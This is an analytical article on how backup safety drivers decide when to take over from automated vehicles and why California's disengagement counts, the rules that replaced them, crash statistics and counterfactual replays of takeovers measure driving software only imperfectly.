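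### What a remote driver loses

A remote driver sees the road late, because the video takes time to arrive, and the brake command takes more time to travel back. If these delays add up to *L*, the condition for stopping in time becomes:

*v* × (*t* + *L*) + *v*²/(2*b*) ≤ *D*

At 30 km/h, every tenth of a second of delay uses up another 0.8 metres of road.

The UK government expects remote safety drivers to understand and handle connection delays, but does not set a maximum. A company could calculate one for its own route. If its remote drivers need 1.5 seconds to notice a problem and brake, and the car normally brakes 20 metres from a crosswalk, the connection delay can be no more than 0.3 seconds. If the car normally brakes at 40 metres, the delay can be up to 2.7 seconds, although few people would want to drive using video that delayed.

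The company should base this calculation on the longest network delay it expects on the route, because an average would understate the delay when the network is slow. The UK code recommends recording the delay during trials, which would show how long it can get. If the connection fails, the remote driver cannot intervene, so the vehicle must be able to stop by itself.

### How sure the driver needs to be

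Even with enough time, the driver must decide how much evidence of a failure to wait for before taking over. Let *p* be the probability that the software has failed, *C* the harm from missing a failure, and *c* the harm from a needless intervention.

If the driver does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × *C*. If the driver intervenes, the cost is *c* when the software would have coped, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *c*. This assumes that a necessary intervention costs nothing and always works. The driver should intervene when doing nothing has the higher expected cost:

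*p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

This is the same as:

*p* > *c*/(*c* + *C*)

If a missed failure is a thousand times as bad as a needless intervention, the driver should take over once the probability of failure passes 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. At exactly that probability, the driver would intervene needlessly about 1,000 times for every failure prevented. The overall share of needless interventions would be lower, because some situations are obviously dangerous, but most interventions can still be needless when the driver is doing the job well.

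The rule assumes that the driver must decide now. If there is still time, waiting may be better, because the car may begin to brake and show that the driver doesn't need to intervene. Suppose the late-braking car's software misses one pedestrian in 10,000. When it detects the pedestrian, it has begun to brake by the 18-metre point in 99 runs out of 100.

At 25 metres, the car is still at full speed, as is normal for this car. The probability of failure is still 0.01%, well below the threshold, so the driver should keep watching. At 18 metres, the car would usually have started braking, but it has not. The probability of failure has risen to about 1%, ten times the threshold. The driver has about 1.6 seconds left to apply the brakes and should do so at once, although the car would have stopped by itself in 99 of every 100 such cases.

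Making 99 unnecessary stops is better than hitting one pedestrian, but it leaves engineers with 100 interventions that look much the same, which makes it hard to find the one that involved a dangerous fault.

When a missed failure could kill someone and a needless intervention would cause only a short delay, treating the failure as a thousand times worse may greatly understate the difference. If it were treated as a million times worse, the driver would have to take over at a one-in-a-million chance of failure. The car would then hardly ever drive itself near pedestrians, and there would be little point in testing it there. A company that tests on public roads accepts some risk in exchange for information, so *c*, the harm from a needless intervention, includes the information lost. This holds even though pedestrians bear much of the risk and never agreed to the exchange.

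The harm a needless intervention could do also changes from moment to moment. Hard braking does almost no harm on an empty road, but it could cause a crash if a lorry is close behind. If the lorry made a needless intervention a tenth as harmful as a missed failure, the threshold would rise from 0.1% to about 9%. Some of the drivers Chu and colleagues interviewed already had to watch the road behind them, because cautious software stopped so readily that other vehicles might run into the car. Braking gently at first is often a sensible compromise, since it gives the driver more time and the vehicle behind more warning.

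### What moves the threshold in practice

Many of the pressures on backup drivers act like changes in the consequences of taking over or not, even though drivers do not calculate probabilities. The clearest evidence comes from the interviews in China, where drivers were responsible for both the car's safety and the quality of the data their takeovers produced.

Companies gave opposite instructions depending on whether they valued safety or data more. Those that put safety first asked their drivers to take over early. Others wanted drivers to hold off, because a driver who steps in at the first sign of trouble never finds out what the car would have done. One driver said, "My company wants us to be less sensitive to takeovers." Under the cost rule, a company that values data more assigns a higher cost, *c*, to needless interventions. If *c* were ten times larger, the threshold in the earlier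 example would rise from about 0.1% to about 1%.

The drivers mostly followed these instructions when little was at stake, but in an emergency they acted on instinct rather than company policy. An instruction to wait longer may therefore have little effect on a driver who sees a child run into the road. It matters more in ordinary situations, such as slightly late braking or a hesitant lane change, which are far more common.

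Of the 26 drivers, 21 said that in a risky situation they would rather take control themselves, even if the software's decision might be correct. One would keep doing so even after being wrong many times. Chu and colleagues treat this partly as a human limitation and ask how people could learn to leave control with a system that has proved accurate. Under the cost rule, however, the preference can be reasonable. If a missed failure would do enough harm, a driver should take over even when they know that the software is usually right. The preference becomes a problem when intervening is dangerous, or when the driver's judgement is much worse than the software's.

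Experience with a car changes when a driver should take over. A driver who learns that the car copes well with vehicles cutting in can wait longer, while one who learns that it misses low objects should act sooner. One driver needed about a year to get to know the car and predict its behaviour. This learning is useful, but much of it happened by trial and error in traffic. Drivers reported that once they were no longer novices, companies gave less attention to what they understood about the car.

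A software update can make some of what a driver has learned about the system wrong. According to one driver, engineers usually gave only a rough idea of what a new version was like and did not know when it might malfunction. Even an update that made the car brake earlier could be dangerous. If the car normally began braking at 40 metres instead of 20, a driver used to the old version would still wait for it to brake at 20 metres, even though not braking at 40 was already a sign of failure. AVSC advises companies to choose drivers who expect the system to fail, and not to let a run of successes weaken that expectation.

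Fear of blame mostly seems to encourage early takeovers. When Chu and colleagues conducted the interviews in 2022, Chinese law held the backup driver responsible for traffic offences, even those committed by the software. Drivers could lose licence points that their employers could not restore. Eight of the 26 interviewees said that their companies would punish or even dismiss them for an accident.

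Some companies had a more lenient policy and accepted more of the responsibility for crashes that happened while the software was driving. This could instead discourage drivers from taking over, because a driver who grabbed the wheel at the last second could become partly responsible. However, a driver who did nothing might be blamed for failing to supervise. Several drivers said they would still try to prevent the crash. That may well be true, but few people would tell an interviewer that they would let a car crash to protect their job.

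Curiosity can delay a takeover. One driver admitted to occasionally breaking the rules by letting the car continue when it behaved strangely on an empty road, to see what it would do. This is partly defensible because a failure does less harm when nobody is nearby. But the driver may have overlooked someone, and AVSC says that companies should run fault-injection exercises only on closed courses.

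Carrying passengers could raise or lower the threshold for taking over. A crash would endanger more people, which is a reason to take over earlier, but hard braking can hurt someone who is standing or not wearing a seatbelt, which is a reason to avoid needless interventions. TRL planned to run its minibus without passengers at first and to admit the public only if the findings from that phase allowed it. A driver used to braking hard in an empty vehicle would need to adjust once passengers were on board.

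### How much drivers differ

There is little research on how backup drivers differ. Chu and colleagues present their study as the first empirical evidence of what the job is like. Their interviews give reasons why drivers' thresholds might differ, but do not measure the difference in metres or seconds. They recruited some drivers through personal contacts and referrals, and only two of the 26 were women, so the proportions may not hold for backup drivers in general.

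Indirect evidence comes from earlier research on how people follow other vehicles, which found substantial differences between drivers, according to Wang and Zhou. People who keep different distances when driving themselves probably don't all become uneasy at the same moment in an automated car.

Age does not reliably predict these differences. Liang and colleagues cite one experiment in which older drivers took an average of 4.33 seconds to respond to a takeover request and younger drivers took 3.61. Another found no significant difference. Some of the Chinese drivers said companies preferred to hire younger people, expecting them to react faster, but Chu and colleagues found no solid evidence that younger drivers supervised better. Drivers who react more slowly may still be safer if they take over earlier.

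Professional drivers may also behave differently from volunteers in experiments. Chu and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people under time pressure tended to accept an automated system's suggestion, whereas the backup drivers said they would do the opposite. This could be because the drivers had real accidents to fear and long experience of the software's mistakes. However, researchers observed the volunteers' behaviour, while the drivers only described theirs.

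Researchers could measure how much backup drivers differ in when they take over by showing many of them the same recorded traffic situations and asking each to press a pedal when they would take over. A test track would be more realistic, since the drivers would feel the car's movement.

A small difference in threshold can have a large effect on the results. Two drivers might each supervise the late-braking car for 1,000 approaches to the crosswalk. One brakes whenever the car is still at full speed at 25 metres, and the other waits until 18 metres. The car covers the distance between those points in less than a second, but the first driver would intervene 1,000 times and the second about 10 times, with the same software.

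## What do counts of interventions measure?

A count of interventions depends on the backup driver's threshold for intervening as well as the quality of the software. California nevertheless required developers to report this count every year for over a decade, and it became the best-known public measure of progress in automated driving. The state dropped the requirement in April 2026.

### How disengagements became a ranking

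California's 2014 rule defined a disengagement as the end of automated driving when the technology failed or when safe operation required the backup driver to take control immediately. Each year, every company had to list these events with their causes and the type of road, and report how many miles its cars had driven themselves. The DMV released the first reports in January 2016. Anyone could then calculate miles per disengagement, the only figure that covered nearly every developer testing in the state.

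Companies disagreed about when safety "required" a takeover. In its first report, Google, whose car project became Waymo, listed 341 disengagements in 424,331 miles, or one every 1,244 miles. It said its cars left automated mode many thousands of times a year, but it considered most of these exits routine and did not count them.

Apple at first counted disengagements much more broadly. Its report for 2018 listed 69,510 in 79,745 miles, about one every 1.1 miles. In July 2018, it started to single out "important" disengagements, those where a safety problem or traffic violation might otherwise have followed. It counted 28 of these in the next 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles. The second interval is more than 1,700 times as long as the first, mostly because the definition was narrower.

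Journalists still turned the reports into yearly rankings. In the reports for 2019, the Chinese company Baidu came first with 18,050 miles per disengagement, ahead of Waymo with 13,219. But Baidu's figure came from only six disengagements in 108,300 miles, while Waymo's came from 110 in about 1.45 million. If disengagements occur independently and at a steady rate, six in that distance is consistent with a true average between about 8,300 and 49,000 miles. Waymo's figure is well inside that range, so the reports could not show which company had the higher true average, even if both had counted disengagements the same way.

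Some companies near the top of the ranking also rejected it. In January 2020, Cruise co-founder Kyle Vogt argued in a post called *The Disengagement Myth* that the figure could not show whether a car was ready for commercial service.

### What researchers learned from the reports

The reports were also the largest public source of data on how automated vehicles failed, and researchers used them heavily. In *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements* (2018), Francesca Favarò, Sky Eurich and Nazanin Nader assembled the reports from 2014 to 2017, calculated how far cars drove between disengagements, followed the trend over time and classified the causes. The companies' records were fragmented, and the researchers identified several shortcomings in the state's reporting rules.

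Subho Banerjee, Saurabh Jha and colleagues (2018) covered a similar period in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* Their data included 144 vehicles, 1,116,605 automated miles, 5,328 disengagements and 42 crashes. They used software to classify each disengagement by type of fault, based on the companies' written descriptions. They attributed 64% to the machine-learning systems that perceive the road and decide what the car should do.

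By one estimate, automated vehicles had 15 to 4,000 times as many crashes per mile as human drivers. Test companies had to report even trivial collisions, which ordinary drivers often leave unreported, so this comparison probably makes the test vehicles look worse than they were. The same study's finding about causes is more useful, although it relies on companies' own descriptions, some of which were only a few words long.

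When Alexandra Boggs, Ramin Arvin and Asad Khattak (2020) published *Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements*, the record had grown to 159,840 disengagements and 3,669,472 miles. They used a subset with enough detail to model statistically whether the system or the human ended automated driving. The human was more likely to be the one who ended it on ordinary streets than on freeways. The share of disengagements started by the system rose slightly as a company's testing programme aged.

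That rise could mean that systems had become better at detecting their own problems, or that backup drivers had come to trust them and waited longer to intervene. The reports don't show how much each explanation contributed. The result for streets suggests that counts from city driving depend especially on human judgement.

The totals in these two papers also show how much the definition of a disengagement mattered. Banerjee and colleagues' data works out at one disengagement every 210 miles, and the later set at one every 23. The rate was higher in the later set mostly because Apple and Uber counted disengagements very broadly. Together they reported about 140,000 for 2018 alone, or 87% of the later total.

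### Two identical cars with different scores

Suppose two cars with the same software each drive 50,000 miles on the same routes. Each has five failures in which it would hit someone if nobody intervened, and 500 doubtful moments, such as slightly late braking, that the software would handle safely.

One cautious backup driver takes over in 200 of the doubtful moments. Another waits longer and takes over in 20, but as a result reacts too late to one of the dangerous failures.

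| | Cautious driver | Patient driver |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures caught | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Takeovers in doubtful moments | 200 of 500 | 20 of 500 |
| Total disengagements | 205 | 24 |
| Miles per disengagement | 244 | 2,083 |
| Crashes | 0 | 1 |

The patient driver's car scores more than eight times better, although both cars run the same software and only this one has crashed. The missed failure even improves the score slightly, because catching it would have brought the car to 25 disengagements and a score of 2,000.

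If engineers eliminate four of the five dangerous failures, the cautious driver's total falls from 205 interventions to 201, and the score rises from 244 to 249 miles per intervention. The published figure improves by only 2% because nearly all the interventions are needless ones, which a careful driver should expect to make often.

The cautious driver's company could also decide afterwards that the 200 takeovers in doubtful moments had not been necessary for safety. It would then report five disengagements, or one every 10,000 miles. Under the old rule, the same car, with the same driver on the same trips, could therefore score either 244 or 10,000 miles per disengagement.

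Routes also have a large effect on disengagement rates. Suppose a car has one disengagement every 5,000 miles on freeways and one every 200 miles in a city centre. If it drives 90% of its miles on freeways and the rest in the city, it averages about 1,470 miles per disengagement. If those shares are reversed, it averages about 220. Rain, darkness and school traffic can shift the average in the same way.

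A company's supervised fleet can have more disengagements per mile as its cars improve. Once the cars can drive the easy parts of a city without backup drivers, the company moves those drivers to new areas and harder conditions. The easier miles then no longer count toward the supervised fleet's rate.

A company can get a better score by improving its software, choosing easier roads, counting fewer events or telling its drivers to wait longer before intervening. Only better software makes the vehicle safer, and waiting longer makes the test more dangerous. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, warned the California DMV that counting disengagements could discourage backup drivers from intervening early, but gave no evidence that this had happened in California. Chu and colleagues did find companies in China that discouraged early takeovers, but the companies' aim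 was to collect better data rather than to improve a public ranking.

### The change of April 2026

A year before it abolished its count of disengagements, the California DMV planned to expand it. The department's *Initial Statement of Reasons* for the April 2025 proposal described monthly reports with standard categories. These would have separated takeovers that the driver judged appropriate from those in which the system detected its own abnormal behaviour, left its design domain or brought the car to a minimal risk condition. Companies would have had to report a takeover even if a later simulation suggested it was unnecessary. They could have left out only expected disengagements, such as those in a planned test or at the edge of the permitted area.

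This would have let readers see how many takeovers came from drivers' judgement, and it would have stopped companies from using simulation to remove events from the count. Counts from cautious drivers would still not have been comparable with counts from patient ones.

After developers opposed the plan, the California DMV changed its mind. In its final explanation, it wrote that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights", mainly because the reports included precautionary and routine interventions, which need not involve a system failure. The example of the two identical cars shows that the industry's criticism of the measure was sound, although the industry also had an obvious interest in ending an embarrassing comparison.

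The department's verdict is still a little too harsh. If a company kept its routes, its drivers' instructions and its definition the same, yearly changes in its count could reflect changes in its software. The written descriptions also helped researchers identify common types of failure. The counts were much less suited to comparing companies, which was their main public use.

California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the new regulations, replaces the count of interventions with two main measures for supervised tests. Companies must report hard braking by the automated driving system and takeovers prompted by a system failure. Both requirements began no earlier than late August 2026, 120 days after the regulations took effect, so the new record is at most a few months old.

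For driverless tests, companies instead report "immobilizations," in which a car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue without help. A backup driver in the same situation would drive on. A company's record therefore changes when it removes its drivers, even if its cars get stuck just as often.

### Who decides that the system failed?

The regulations define a reportable system failure as a malfunction, in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that stops the system from reliably doing its part of the driving "on a sustained basis". This includes cases where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited". Each month, a company must list every time a backup driver took over in response to such a failure. The California DMV requires the time, the location and a plain-language description of the cause. Companies may not leave out a failure because a simulation predicts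 it would have been harmless.

The company is the first to judge whether a takeover followed a failure. The DMV can demand up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before a system failure. But if the company classifies a doubtful takeover as a precaution, the event does not appear in the monthly report, and the DMV may have no reason to ask about it.

People can disagree in good faith about what counts as a "malfunction". Engineers distinguish between a part that breaks and a system that works as designed but cannot handle a situation. California's requirements for safety cases list these separately, as "functional safety" and "safety of the intended function". In the Tempe crash, the sensors worked and the software followed its flawed programming, so on a narrow reading nothing had malfunctioned.

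A broader reading is probably closer to what the department wants. Its list of possible causes includes weather, construction and the actions of other road users, none of which has to break any part of the car. But the words "on a sustained basis" support a narrower reading, because a car that overlooks one cyclist and then drives normally has arguably not lost its ability to drive. Two companies could read the rule differently in good faith, as Google and Apple did with the old rule.

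The California DMV's argument that the new measure records objective events rather than "subjective driver actions" is only partly right. A report still depends on a driver taking over, and someone must then decide why the driver did so. Much of the subjective judgement has moved from the driver to the company's review of its logs.

### What an early takeover now hides

Under the new rule, a backup driver can brake for a pedestrian at the first sign of doubt without harming the company's record. This is an improvement because the company can no longer protect its record by discouraging precautionary takeovers. But the driver may have braked just before the software would have failed, and that takeover wouldn't count against the company either.

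In the example of the two cars, which run the same software, suppose the cautious driver takes over so early that three of the five dangerous failures never become visible. The company reports the other two, or one failure every 25,000 miles. The patient driver lets the failures develop and catches four of the five, which gives one reported failure every 12,500 miles. The cautious driver's car now looks twice as good as the other, whereas under the old measure it looked more than eight times worse.

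The new error is less dangerous than the other during the test, since it favours the driver who prevents every crash. It becomes more serious when the company applies to remove its backup drivers, because three dangerous faults would be missing from the list of failures in its application. The company might find them by examining its recordings, but the reporting rule does not require it to investigate every precautionary takeover.

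Drivers' knowledge of the car can also hide its faults. If every driver knows that the car handles roadworks badly and switches to manual control before reaching them, the car has no chance to fail there. A company could record these takeovers as routine, and its monthly report would then show no problem with roadworks.

### Counting hard braking

The second measure, hard braking by the automated system, does not depend on why a driver took over. Under Section 227.66, braking counts if it is harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more. Half a second at 5 metres per second squared slows the car by only 2.5 metres per second, so the car must brake slightly harder or longer to qualify, for example at 6 metres per second squared for half a second.

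The California DMV first proposed a hard-braking threshold of 0.5 g (about 4.9 metres per second squared), with a drop of 7 mph in one second. It based this on insurers' use of driving data and on academic research, including Feng and colleagues (2023), who found that hard braking typically indicates that a driver reacted too slowly. The proposal originally covered all public roads, but the DMV later limited it to faster ones, where it considered unexpected braking more likely to cause a collision.

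That limit excludes many of the places where cars encounter pedestrians. California's usual speed limit in residential districts is 25 mph, so a robotaxi could brake hard for a child there without having to report it. The rule would probably not cover the crosswalk at Alcalá either.

Hard braking can also be the right response, such as when another driver runs a red light. Daimler Truck objected that hard-braking events often reflect safe driving. Waymo questioned their relevance to safety and asked the DMV to keep the data confidential so that people would not misinterpret it. Tesla wanted to count only more extreme cases, such as those that activate the anti-lock brakes. These objections are reasonable if people treat every event as a fault.

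The details in each report help to separate good braking from bad. When a company reports what its car braked for, it can choose "no recognized object". A car that repeatedly brakes hard for nothing has a problem, whatever its total. Distance and closing speed also help. If a car starts braking 15 metres from an object while closing at 15 metres per second, it is one second from impact at that speed, and the event deserves a closer look.

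The backup driver affects this measure too. If the driver brakes first, automated driving ends and the stop does not count, however hard it is. Drivers who take over early therefore reduce the number of braking events counted as well as the number of visible failures.

### What critics and supporters wanted

Most developers welcomed the end of disengagement reports but wanted a narrower replacement. Kodiak, which develops automated trucks, found the definition of a system failure vague and feared it would bring back disengagement reporting under another name. Kodiak preferred to rely mainly on crash reports. The California DMV answered that crashes reveal a problem only after the harm has happened.

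Waymo asked to report only failures that would probably have ended the trip at once if nobody had intervened. Nuro wanted to exclude expected failures and planned tests. The DMV refused both requests because a narrower rule could miss dangerous events, and it thought companies would disagree about what counted as "unexpected". This was sensible, although companies can also disagree about what counts as a "malfunction".

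The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, pointed out that the new figures have no human baseline. Nobody has a matching count of how often ordinary truck drivers in California brake this hard on the same roads. The department replied that it could still use the data to follow trends. The data can show trends for one company over time, but not whether a particular number of braking events is acceptable.

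Edge Case Research, a safety company, supported the DMV's greater emphasis on safety cases. It also proposed a statewide database of hazards and near misses, modelled on one in aviation, so that companies could learn from each other's problems. The DMV saw some value in this but considered it outside the scope of the new rules. Such a database could have recorded some of the events that no longer count as reportable takeovers.

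### What outsiders can still compare

The DMV now receives more information, and receives it monthly, but the public may see less of it. San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments asked the state to keep releasing road data for independent research. The California City Transportation Initiative and the Service Employees International Union also wanted public access.

The California DMV declined to promise to release the raw reports, saying that this could disclose trade secrets, personal data or sensitive safety information. It said it might publish combined figures instead. That position is hard to reconcile with its 2025 proposal, where it argued that frequent reporting of crashes and immobilizations would increase public transparency. Industry-wide totals would protect companies' secrets but would not let anyone compare developers.

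Companies must also give the California DMV a redacted version of the information they submit, which the DMV says may be open to requests under the state's public records law. Its usefulness will depend on what companies remove, because researchers would learn little more from a list of system failures without causes or locations than they did from the old count.

Crash reports are the most consistent public record that remains. Companies must send California the same reports they send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, which publishes much of the data. These reports omit the total distance each fleet has driven, so readers cannot calculate a crash rate from them alone. The DMV receives the mileage for each test vehicle every month, but outsiders can see it only if the department or the company releases it.

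## What would have happened if the backup driver had not intervened?

Once a backup driver takes over, nobody can observe what the software would have done next. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, point out that only one action is taken in each episode on a real road, so no recording of the alternative can exist. A crash record from supervised driving therefore shows how the backup driver and the vehicle performed together.

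Suppose the vehicle alone would crash *r* times per mile, and the backup driver prevents a share *h* of those crashes. The driver's own mistakes cause another *a* crashes per mile. The record then shows a rate of:

*r* × (1 − *h*) + *a*

If a vehicle would crash once every 100,000 miles without a backup driver, and the driver prevents 95% of those crashes, the test would record one crash every 2 million miles, not counting any the driver causes. A much safer or more dangerous vehicle could have the same recorded crash rate if its driver prevented a different share of crashes.

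| Crash rate of the vehicle alone | Share the driver prevents | Crash rate on record |
|---|---|---|
| One per 20,000 miles | 99% | One per 2 million miles |
| One per 100,000 miles | 95% | One per 2 million miles |
| One per 1,000,000 miles | 50% | One per 2 million miles |

Without its backup driver, the worst of these vehicles would crash 50 times as often as the best. An outsider who knows only the numbers of crashes and miles driven cannot tell the worst from the best, because the record does not include *h*.

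The formula also means that a bad supervised record is more informative than a good one. Fortune (2026) reports that Tesla's Austin robotaxis had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles up to mid-January 2026, about one every 57,000 miles. According to Electrek, a safety monitor who could intervene was in the car for all of those miles. Unless the monitors caused some of the crashes, the cars alone would have crashed at least that often. Tesla estimates that an average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, but the comparison is rough because companies report scrapes that ordinary drivers may not.

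### What crash-free miles can establish

A developer may have no crashes to report. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate λ per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−λ*n*). That chance falls to 5% when λ*n* is about 3. After *n* crash-free miles, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the crash rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

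For 50,000 miles, the minimum that California sets for a light vehicle, the upper limit on the crash rate is 3/50,000, or about one crash every 16,700 miles. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that human drivers had 4.06 crashes per million miles of the kind people would typically report to the police, or about one every 246,000 miles. A car could crash almost 15 times as often as the human drivers and still have a 5% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash. A car exactly as safe as the human drivers would do so about four times in five.

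With a backup driver on board, the upper limit on the crash rate applies to the driver and the vehicle together. If the driver prevents 95% of crashes, 50,000 crash-free miles show only that the vehicle alone would crash less often than about once every 830 miles. The developer has to assume the 95% figure, because the record does not show what share of crashes the driver prevented.

At the human crash rate in the IIHS study, an automated car would need about 740,000 crash-free miles to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) cites a similar estimate, based on national crash figures and 99% confidence, of 725,000 miles for a car and 2.6 million for a heavy truck. Those miles must be "without incident and without human assistance", and a supervised test cannot meet the second condition if the backup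 driver ever has to help.

The rule of three also assumes that the crash rate stays the same, so the count should strictly start again when the developer changes the software or moves to harder roads. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compared the classical calculation with several Bayesian ones, which combine the test results with a prior belief about the vehicle. For claims about fatal crashes, every method required more test miles than would be practical to drive.

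### Replaying a takeover

Developers try to fill in the missing outcomes by counterfactual simulation, a computer replay that estimates what would have happened without the intervention. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how Waymo did this:

1. The simulation starts from the car's recorded position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, together with what its sensors recorded.
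2. Waymo's driving software responds to the recorded scene and controls a simulated car from that point on.
3. Everyone else moves exactly as they did in the recording. If the simulated car never overlaps with another road user, the replay ends without a contact.
4. If there is an overlap, a model of human behaviour replaces the other road user's recorded movement. After a reaction time, the simulated person brakes or swerves within human limits.
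5. If the two still touch, analysts estimate the likelihood of injury from what the car hit, the speed and the angle of impact.

The fourth step is necessary because other people respond to what the backup driver did. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The backup driver sees that the pedestrian does not intend to cross, takes over and resumes the original speed, so the vehicle behind has no reason to brake. In the replay, the software keeps slowing the car and the recorded vehicle behind runs into it, although a real driver would probably have slowed too.

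In the earlier crosswalk example, the backup driver braked 30 metres from the crosswalk, before anyone could see whether the software would brake at 20. A replay could continue the car's approach to 20 metres and show whether the software brakes there. It would be less reliable for predicting what the pedestrian would have done, because the pedestrian might have stepped out only because the car was already slowing.

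Replays also help engineers decide which takeovers to act on. *DRARL* (2025) sorted 2,843 disengagements and rebuilt typical cases in a simulator. It puts takeovers with no identifiable cause in a separate class, so that engineers do not retrain the software to fix a problem that does not exist.

### Waymo's count of contacts that never happened

Schwall and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, applied this method to 6.1 million miles that its cars drove with backup drivers around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019. They added 65,000 driverless miles from 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. They counted every contact, however slight, including a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. For each replay they used the software version the car was running at the time. Using the newest version would have biased the results in Waymo's favor, because engineers had improved it by studying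 the same takeovers.

The researchers counted 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones. Two of the 29 were real collisions that happened after the backup driver took over. The researchers counted the simulated outcome for these two because the collisions would have been somewhat worse without the takeover.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, with one vehicle crossing or turning | 1 | 14 |
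| Sideswipe, both vehicles going the same way | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist running into the car | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

The backup drivers changed the types of crashes recorded as well as the number. A driver can do little when another vehicle hits the back of a car waiting at a light, so those collisions still happened. But the driver can brake for a vehicle that pulls out of a side road, so nearly all the angled collisions happened only in the simulation. Anyone who studied only the actual collisions would conclude that these cars' main problem was being hit from behind.

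In nearly all the events, another road user had broken a rule or made a mistake. In 11 of the 15 angled events, the other vehicle failed to give way. The researchers did not expect life-threatening injuries from any of the 47 actual or simulated contacts, but they cautioned that 6.1 million miles is too few to say how often crashes that severe would happen.

The effect of including simulated crashes is clearest for the eight contacts severe enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle. One happened in driverless operation, and the other seven came from supervised driving, two of them real and five simulated. The two real crashes amount to 0.33 per million miles, about a quarter of the current human benchmark of 1.32 for Phoenix on Waymo's safety data page. Adding the five simulated crashes raises the supervised rate to 1.15, roughly level with the benchmark. The comparison is rough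 because seven events are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 0.5 and 2.4 per million miles, and the benchmark covers different years and streets.

The total also depends on how many contacts the simulation missed. Schwall and colleagues found no contact in more than 99.9% of the simulated takeovers. Since 27 takeovers led to a purely simulated contact, there must have been more than 27,000 takeovers. If the simulation missed a contact in one of every thousand, it missed about as many contacts as it found.

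### How would everyone else have reacted?

The result of the simulated head-on collision depends heavily on an assumption about the other driver. Late at night, a vehicle was travelling the wrong way in the Waymo car's lane. In the simulation, the Waymo software braked fully and stopped, and the other vehicle hit the stationary car at 29 mph. The researchers assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would not react at all. That is reasonable for someone driving on the wrong side of the road, but a late swerve could have turned the crash into a near miss.

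For simplicity, Waymo's model used one fixed response to each situation, although real drivers differ in how quickly they react and whether they are looking. Schwall and colleagues accept that some simulated crashes might never have happened, and that some takeover situations that looked harmless might have ended in a crash if the other driver had been distracted. They call such simulations "informative, but not definitive", and suggest that assigning probabilities to a range of outcomes could improve them.

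*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how much the results can change when simulated traffic can react. The study rebuilt recorded street scenes as three-dimensional simulations and tested four driving programs in them, running each episode once with the recorded traffic and once with traffic that could react. Across 656 pairs of runs, collisions that were not the tested car's fault fell from 195 with recorded traffic to 9 with reactive traffic. Nearly all of the 195 were rear-end collisions, in which a recorded vehicle drove into a car that was no longer following its original path. Collisions that were the tested car's fault rose from 113 to 139, a difference that could be due to chance.

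A replay that leaves out other people's reactions therefore produces crashes that would not have happened, so Waymo was right to model those reactions. But the results depend heavily on the choice of model. When Li and colleagues replaced their traffic with a few simple simulated vehicles, about half of the episodes switched between collision and no collision. Only 5% to 6% switched when they reran the unchanged simulation. The simpler set-up also had fewer vehicles, so the researchers treat the larger figure as an upper limit on the effect of the behaviour model.

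*Apollo World* (2026) varied the behaviour of simulated road users more directly, in scenes with dense traffic. The tested car collided in 3.8% of cases under the default setting, 2.1% when the other road users were most cautious and 15.6% when they were most aggressive. A developer could therefore cut its simulated collision rate by almost half by choosing the cautious setting, without changing the driving software.

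Simulated drivers can be too cautious to crash. In a pilot for *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), one simulated vehicle followed another that braked. With the standard settings of a widely used driver model, the follower kept such a large gap that no run ended in contact. The simulation showed danger only after the researchers added a realistic mix of timid and aggressive drivers.

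Comparing models' crash rates with real ones is one way to choose between them. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) found that a model with occasional large departures from normal driving produced crash rates statistically consistent with real-world data. A model based on the bell curve, in which large departures are much rarer, produced too few crashes. This is good evidence that a simulator must include unusual behaviour, but a model can match the overall crash rate and still be wrong about the driver following a particular test car.

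*ReactSim-Bench* (2026) comes closer to the situation after a takeover. It moves the automated vehicle off its recorded path so that it would conflict with the recorded traffic, then tests whether simulated road users respond sensibly. It includes only conflicts that reasonable behaviour could avoid. But a sensible response may differ from what the real person would have done, and Li and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether their own reactive traffic matches real driving.

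### When the replay forgets what happened

Some developers now use driving world models, AI systems that learn from driving footage and generate video of what might happen next. Zhang and colleagues found that these models can leave out the event an investigator wants to study. In one example, a red car emerged from a side street as the test car approached a junction. The researchers gave a model the footage from before the red car appeared and used it to generate what would have followed if the test car had accelerated. The resulting video was believable but did not include the red car.

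The model's input did not include the footage from after the point of change. The earlier footage is enough to judge what *could* happen, but judging what *would* have happened in this episode also requires evidence of what everyone else went on to do. Waymo's 2020 method used that evidence by starting from the other road users' recorded movements.

Zhang and colleagues measured this problem with a simulator that could run the same world twice with different actions, which showed them what would have happened under each. Two world models failed to match what happened in the alternative run, but they recovered much of what they had missed when the researchers also supplied the later footage. The other road users in these tests did not respond to the test car at all. The researchers consider that acceptable for about a second after the change in action, roughly a human reaction time, but the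 risk of a crash after a takeover may last longer.

### The motorcyclist in Mountain View

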